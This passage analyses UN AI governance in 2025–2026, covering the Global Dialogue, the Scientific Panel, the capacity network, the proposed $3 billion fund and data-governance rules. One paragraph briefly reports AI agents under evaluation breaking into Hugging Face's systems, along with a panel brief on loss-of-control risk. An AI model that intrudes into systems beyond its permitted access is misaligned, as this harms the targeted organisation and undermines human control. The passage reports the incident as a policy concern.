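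Governments made their clearest commitments that summer outside the UN process. At their June meeting in Évian, G7 leaders promised age-appropriate systems and coordinated measures against AI-generated abuse material, as Tanner and colleagues describe. The panel published its report two weeks later, so the report cannot have prompted these promises. The UN process may matter more for countries outside such groups. A ministry with no AI researchers of its own can now cite an international assessment if it chooses to draft a law.

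### Objections and replies

Global Partners Digital warned in 2024 that the field was already crowded and that new bodies with too little support might prove irrelevant. The usual reply is that the Dialogue connects existing efforts, and Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* describes its aim that way. The Scientific Panel also considered other venues too narrow or irregular. The concern about crowding applies more to G7 members, for which the Dialogue repeats conversations they already have in several other places, than to the 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives the Advisory Body counted.

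The criticism of slowness applies more to the Dialogue than to the panel. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could control more capable agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel acted quickly by UN standards, but the Dialogue, where governments are meant to discuss such findings, does not meet again until more than seven months after the brief.

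Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding decisions, and the consensus in August 2025 probably depended on that. As a partial remedy, ECNL and Global Partners Digital suggested raising AI in the Universal Periodic Review, the UN's regular examination of each country's human rights record. This would need no new treaty, and individual governments would at least face questions about AI, though the review could not force them to change course.

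The most serious objection is that the countries that matter most are working outside the UN. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned with chip and AI supply chains. Twenty-nine countries have signed China's agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. At a forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate what others do, like the conductor of an orchestra.

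The rival groups also have weaknesses. Participants at the same forum said that Pax Silica had no public roadmap, and that China's organisation had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. Several saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance. This is a good reason to keep the Dialogue going, but a rule on the most advanced systems would still achieve little without the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters.

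## Capacity building and data governance

The Advisory Body's fourth, fifth and sixth recommendations concern the countries that have almost none of that computing power. They propose a network of training centres, a fund, and a framework for the data that developers use to train AI. Many countries lack the skills, equipment and money to act on what they have agreed, and all three recommendations address this implementation gap. When the network opened in July 2026, the fund was still a proposal, and member states had replaced the data framework with a working group on a broader subject.

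### What each proposal would provide

The Advisory Body designed the three to work together.

| | Capacity development network | Global fund for AI | Global AI data framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Trainers, courses, computing power and data from existing centres | Money, plus donated computing time, models, data and training | Shared definitions, standards and contract templates |
| Who runs it | UN-affiliated centres, with help from the proposed AI office | An independent governing body | A UN agency, such as its trade law commission, starts the process |
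| Who benefits | Officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs | Developers in countries that cannot get these resources otherwise | Local AI developers and the people whose data they use |
| Gap | Scattered training and too little expertise | Too little money and computing power | Missing data and incompatible rules |

The fund would channel some of its money through the network, and both would help store and analyse data shared under the framework. A centre in Senegal, for example, could use the fund's money to rent computing power and the framework's templates to obtain data.

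The members thought it "unrealistic" to promise access to computing power that even the richest countries struggle to buy, and wanted only to "put a floor under the AI divide". They noted that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. They conceded in a footnote that most such clusters lack the graphics chips that advanced AI needs, so the figure is a rough indicator of the divide.

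### The network of centres

Saudi Arabia and Kenya made the first call for a network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). In July 2025, the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) invited member states to create centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. Digital Watch reports that 14 countries had nominated institutions by February 2026. Six were African (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five were Asian (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others were Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago.

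Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed a cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The next day, Guterres said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that more than 20 member states had nominated centres. Some governments had apparently nominated a centre without signing the framework.

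Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide, so that others can find a partner. The centres also plan to write blueprints for countries without such a centre. The offer sheets are close to the matching platform the Advisory Body had in mind, at least for training. Computing power is harder to share, because a centre can put another student through an online course at little cost, but a chip can run only a limited number of jobs at once. None of the first 14 countries was in the G7, and China was the only one with a large share of the world's AI computing power.

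The training that members described in February came from national programmes. Saudi Arabia's Women Elevate, run from a UNESCO centre there, aims to train 25,000 women in AI over three years through a 26-hour online course that leads to a Microsoft certificate. In its first year, 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. Digital Watch also gives a completion rate of 89%, which probably covers only those who started the course, since the 6,000 who finished are 21% of those who registered. India offers officials from other countries about 10,000 funded training places a year, but only some of the courses are about AI.

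UN agencies have their own courses and fellowships, which ITU lists on a shared page. The network could still help a ministry choose among them. However, the number of people trained is weak evidence that the network works, because Women Elevate would have trained the same 6,000 women without it.

Better evidence would show what officials did after their training. The UN Secretary-General cites a German programme for policymakers in which more than 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". One official cannot carry out a national strategy alone, so "implemented" must be meant loosely, perhaps to say that graduates worked on one.

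### A fund for countries at the bottom

In July 2025, António Guterres answered the Compact's request for financing options by proposing a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1–3 billion. He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and little usable data, and most have no AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of all member states and 84% of the least developed countries lacked one.

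The fund would concentrate on tier 0 countries and, in some cases, tier 1. Private investors rarely lend to these countries for AI because the expected returns are too low. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of them acquire a "minimum irreducible" capacity: basic skills, computing power, data and models, a national strategy, and the ability to take part in international work. They would then have a better chance of getting development loans.

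A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would guide the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a voice. Guterres also wanted a platform for funders to coordinate their projects, and a service to match donated computing time, courses and data with countries that asked for them.

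All of this money may still be needed, even though many others have announced funds. A summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion fund for Africa, and Google announced $120 million for AI education and training in September 2024. But several announcements gave no source for the money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

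### How far $3 billion would go

The UN counts 92 vulnerable countries, each of which is a least developed country, a landlocked developing country or a small island state. An equal split of $3 billion would give each country about $33 million, and an equal split of $1 billion would give each about $11 million.

Suppose each country spent a quarter of its share on computing and the rest on skills, data and everything else. Suppose also that renting one advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour, a round figure, since prices vary a lot by chip and contract. Each country could then run about 100 chips day and night for three years with a $3 billion fund, or about 35 with a $1 billion fund. A price of $6 an hour would halve both numbers, while limiting the fund to 30 countries would roughly triple them.

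A hundred chips are enough for a university and a few ministries to adapt existing open models to local languages and run them. They are far too few to train a model that competes with the leading ones, but the fund was never meant for that. The bigger weakness is that governments renting chips would have no hardware left when the money runs out. Guterres wanted the fund to be temporary, so each government would need another way to pay for chips after about three years.

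### Where the money would come from

Most of the money would come from voluntary contributions by governments and foundations. Guterres also suggested several less usual sources.

- Technology companies could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would have to apply this to between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. The suggested model, a charge on airline tickets for the health organisation Unitaid, had raised just over $2.5 billion since 2006.
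- Donors could make binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, which a treasury manager would turn into bonds and sell to investors. The fund would get the cash at once, and the donors' later payments would repay the bondholders. The vaccine alliance Gavi nearly doubled its early funding this way. This brings money forward without adding to it, and AI chips would probably be obsolete long before donors had finished paying for them.
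- Creditors could cancel debt if the debtor government spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity. This would help a country only if it could otherwise have repaid the debt, because cancelling a debt that nobody expects to collect frees no cash.

In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the fund's target was $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July he told the first Global Dialogue that he would "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly, but he announced no contributions. At the same meeting, the South Centre (2026) was still asking for the "establishment of the proposed Global Fund". The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the Compact's requests on AI financing, lists only one milestone, submission of the financing report, and marks it as completed.

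The UN's existing fund for digital matters had received $8.6 million in commitments by March 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). This is less than 0.3% of $3 billion, and it has to cover digital public services and open-source software as well as AI governance. The fund is also meant to pay for people from developing countries to attend the Global Dialogue. In November 2026 Zambia abstained on a UN draft resolution on AI because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. The UN will have much more trouble funding computing if it struggles to pay for travel.

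Even well-established voluntary funds fall short. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres used as a model, had raised $11.4 billion of an $18 billion target when Health Policy Watch published *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States*, although several large donors had yet to pledge. The United States had supplied 40% of the amount raised. It would be unwise to expect it to contribute a similar share to an AI fund, since it objected to the November draft, which merely affirmed the UN's role in discussing AI. The committee passed the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, though some opponents objected mainly on procedural grounds.

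However, governments pledged $3.9 billion to the Global Environment Facility in 2026, so asking for $3 billion is not absurd. But that facility has a long record to show donors, which a new AI fund would lack. The Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative (2026) suggested copying the UN Development Programme, which combines its own core budget with pooled funds and payments from governments that share the cost of projects. This would spread the risk of a donor pulling out, but it would suit the poorest countries less well because they have the least to contribute.

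### What donors get in return

Donors rarely give up all control over their money, and companies would have a commercial interest in what they donate. Guterres proposed that companies provide services at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A ministry that builds its systems on one company's donated computing time may find it expensive to switch providers when the donation ends. Governments have similar motives. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai helped coordinate the founding of the network and trains foreign officials in AI ethics and security governance.

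The proposed safeguards are that recipients must request the help, that contributions and decisions are public, and that commercial interests don't dominate the advisory group. These would help, but the steering committee matters more than the advisory group. Donors and representatives of the recipients would both sit on the committee, but Guterres did not say how many votes each side would have. Recipients would also need contracts that let them move their data and models to another supplier.

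### Rules for training data

The global AI data framework would address a shortage of data. Many languages and regions barely appear in the data that developers use, so AI systems work less well for them. People whose data is valuable also often have no say in how others use it and no share of the proceeds.

Under the framework, countries would agree on common definitions and principles for training data. They would also set standards for provenance, the record of where data came from and how developers may use it. The Advisory Body also proposed data trusts, model agreements and regulated marketplaces for anonymised data. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages data on behalf of the people it concerns and decides who may use it and for what. A model agreement is a template contract that two parties can adapt, so a small ministry doesn't have to draft its own when negotiating with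 a large company's lawyers.

In a hypothetical case, a foreign developer asks a health ministry for two million patient records, including chest X-rays, to train a system that detects tuberculosis. In return, the developer offers public hospitals free use of the system for three years.

The ministry first has to find out whether its own law allows it to share patient data with a developer, since patients gave their information to get treatment. Removing names may not be enough. If a district has only one patient of a certain age with a rare disease, neighbours could recognise that person from the remaining details. The ministry also cannot fully take the data back, because the trained model will retain what it learned even if the developer deletes its copy.

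A country asked to share health records with a foreign AI developer could refuse. This protects privacy, but the country may end up with a system that misses more cases because it was trained on other populations. The country could instead hand over a copy and rely on the contract, although enforcing that contract in a foreign court would be slow and expensive. Or it could put the records in a trust and let the developer train its system on a secure computer inside the country, then take away the finished model but not the records. The trustee could limit how the records are used, check the model for leaked personal details, and give local researchers the same access.

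The trust looks like the best choice if the ministry can afford the computer and the staff. The fund could pay for the equipment, the network could train the staff, and the framework could supply the contract. Without that help, a small trial with a few thousand records would be safer than refusing or transferring all the records. The ministry should also ask for more than three free years, because the hospitals will depend on the system by the time those years end.

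Guterres offered UK Biobank as a model for sharing health data. It gives 30,000 researchers access to curated data under strict privacy rules. But the patients in this example, unlike UK Biobank's participants, did not volunteer for research, so the ministry would have to do more to justify its decision, and a trustee that the health minister can dismiss would not reassure many patients.

### The working group on data governance

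The working group that member states requested instead of this framework deals with data governance as it relates to development. Its mandate covers basic principles, compatibility between data systems, ways to share the benefits of data, and safe data flows across borders. The group had to report to the General Assembly by the session that opened in September 2026, and it can only make recommendations.

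The mandate combines aims that are hard to reconcile. Companies that train AI want data to cross borders with few conditions. The South Centre wants governments to treat training data as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries control who mines it and receive a fair share of the benefits. This would strengthen a health ministry's position in negotiations with AI developers, but it could also let a government sell its citizens' records against their wishes. A country that is alone in imposing strict conditions may also lose developers to a neighbour with looser ones.

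National laws add to the difficulty because countries disagree about when a company may reuse personal data, and some trade agreements restrict laws that require companies to keep data within the country. The Advisory Body answered that its framework would create no new data rights and would help countries align their existing rules. This is convincing for definitions and template contracts, which anyone can ignore, but less so for provenance, because a duty to disclose the sources of training data would need national laws behind it. Developers who might face copyright claims as a result would have good reason to lobby against those laws.

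Data governance is also short of money. The Digital Cooperation Fund has five funding windows, and the one for data governance is the only one that is not active.
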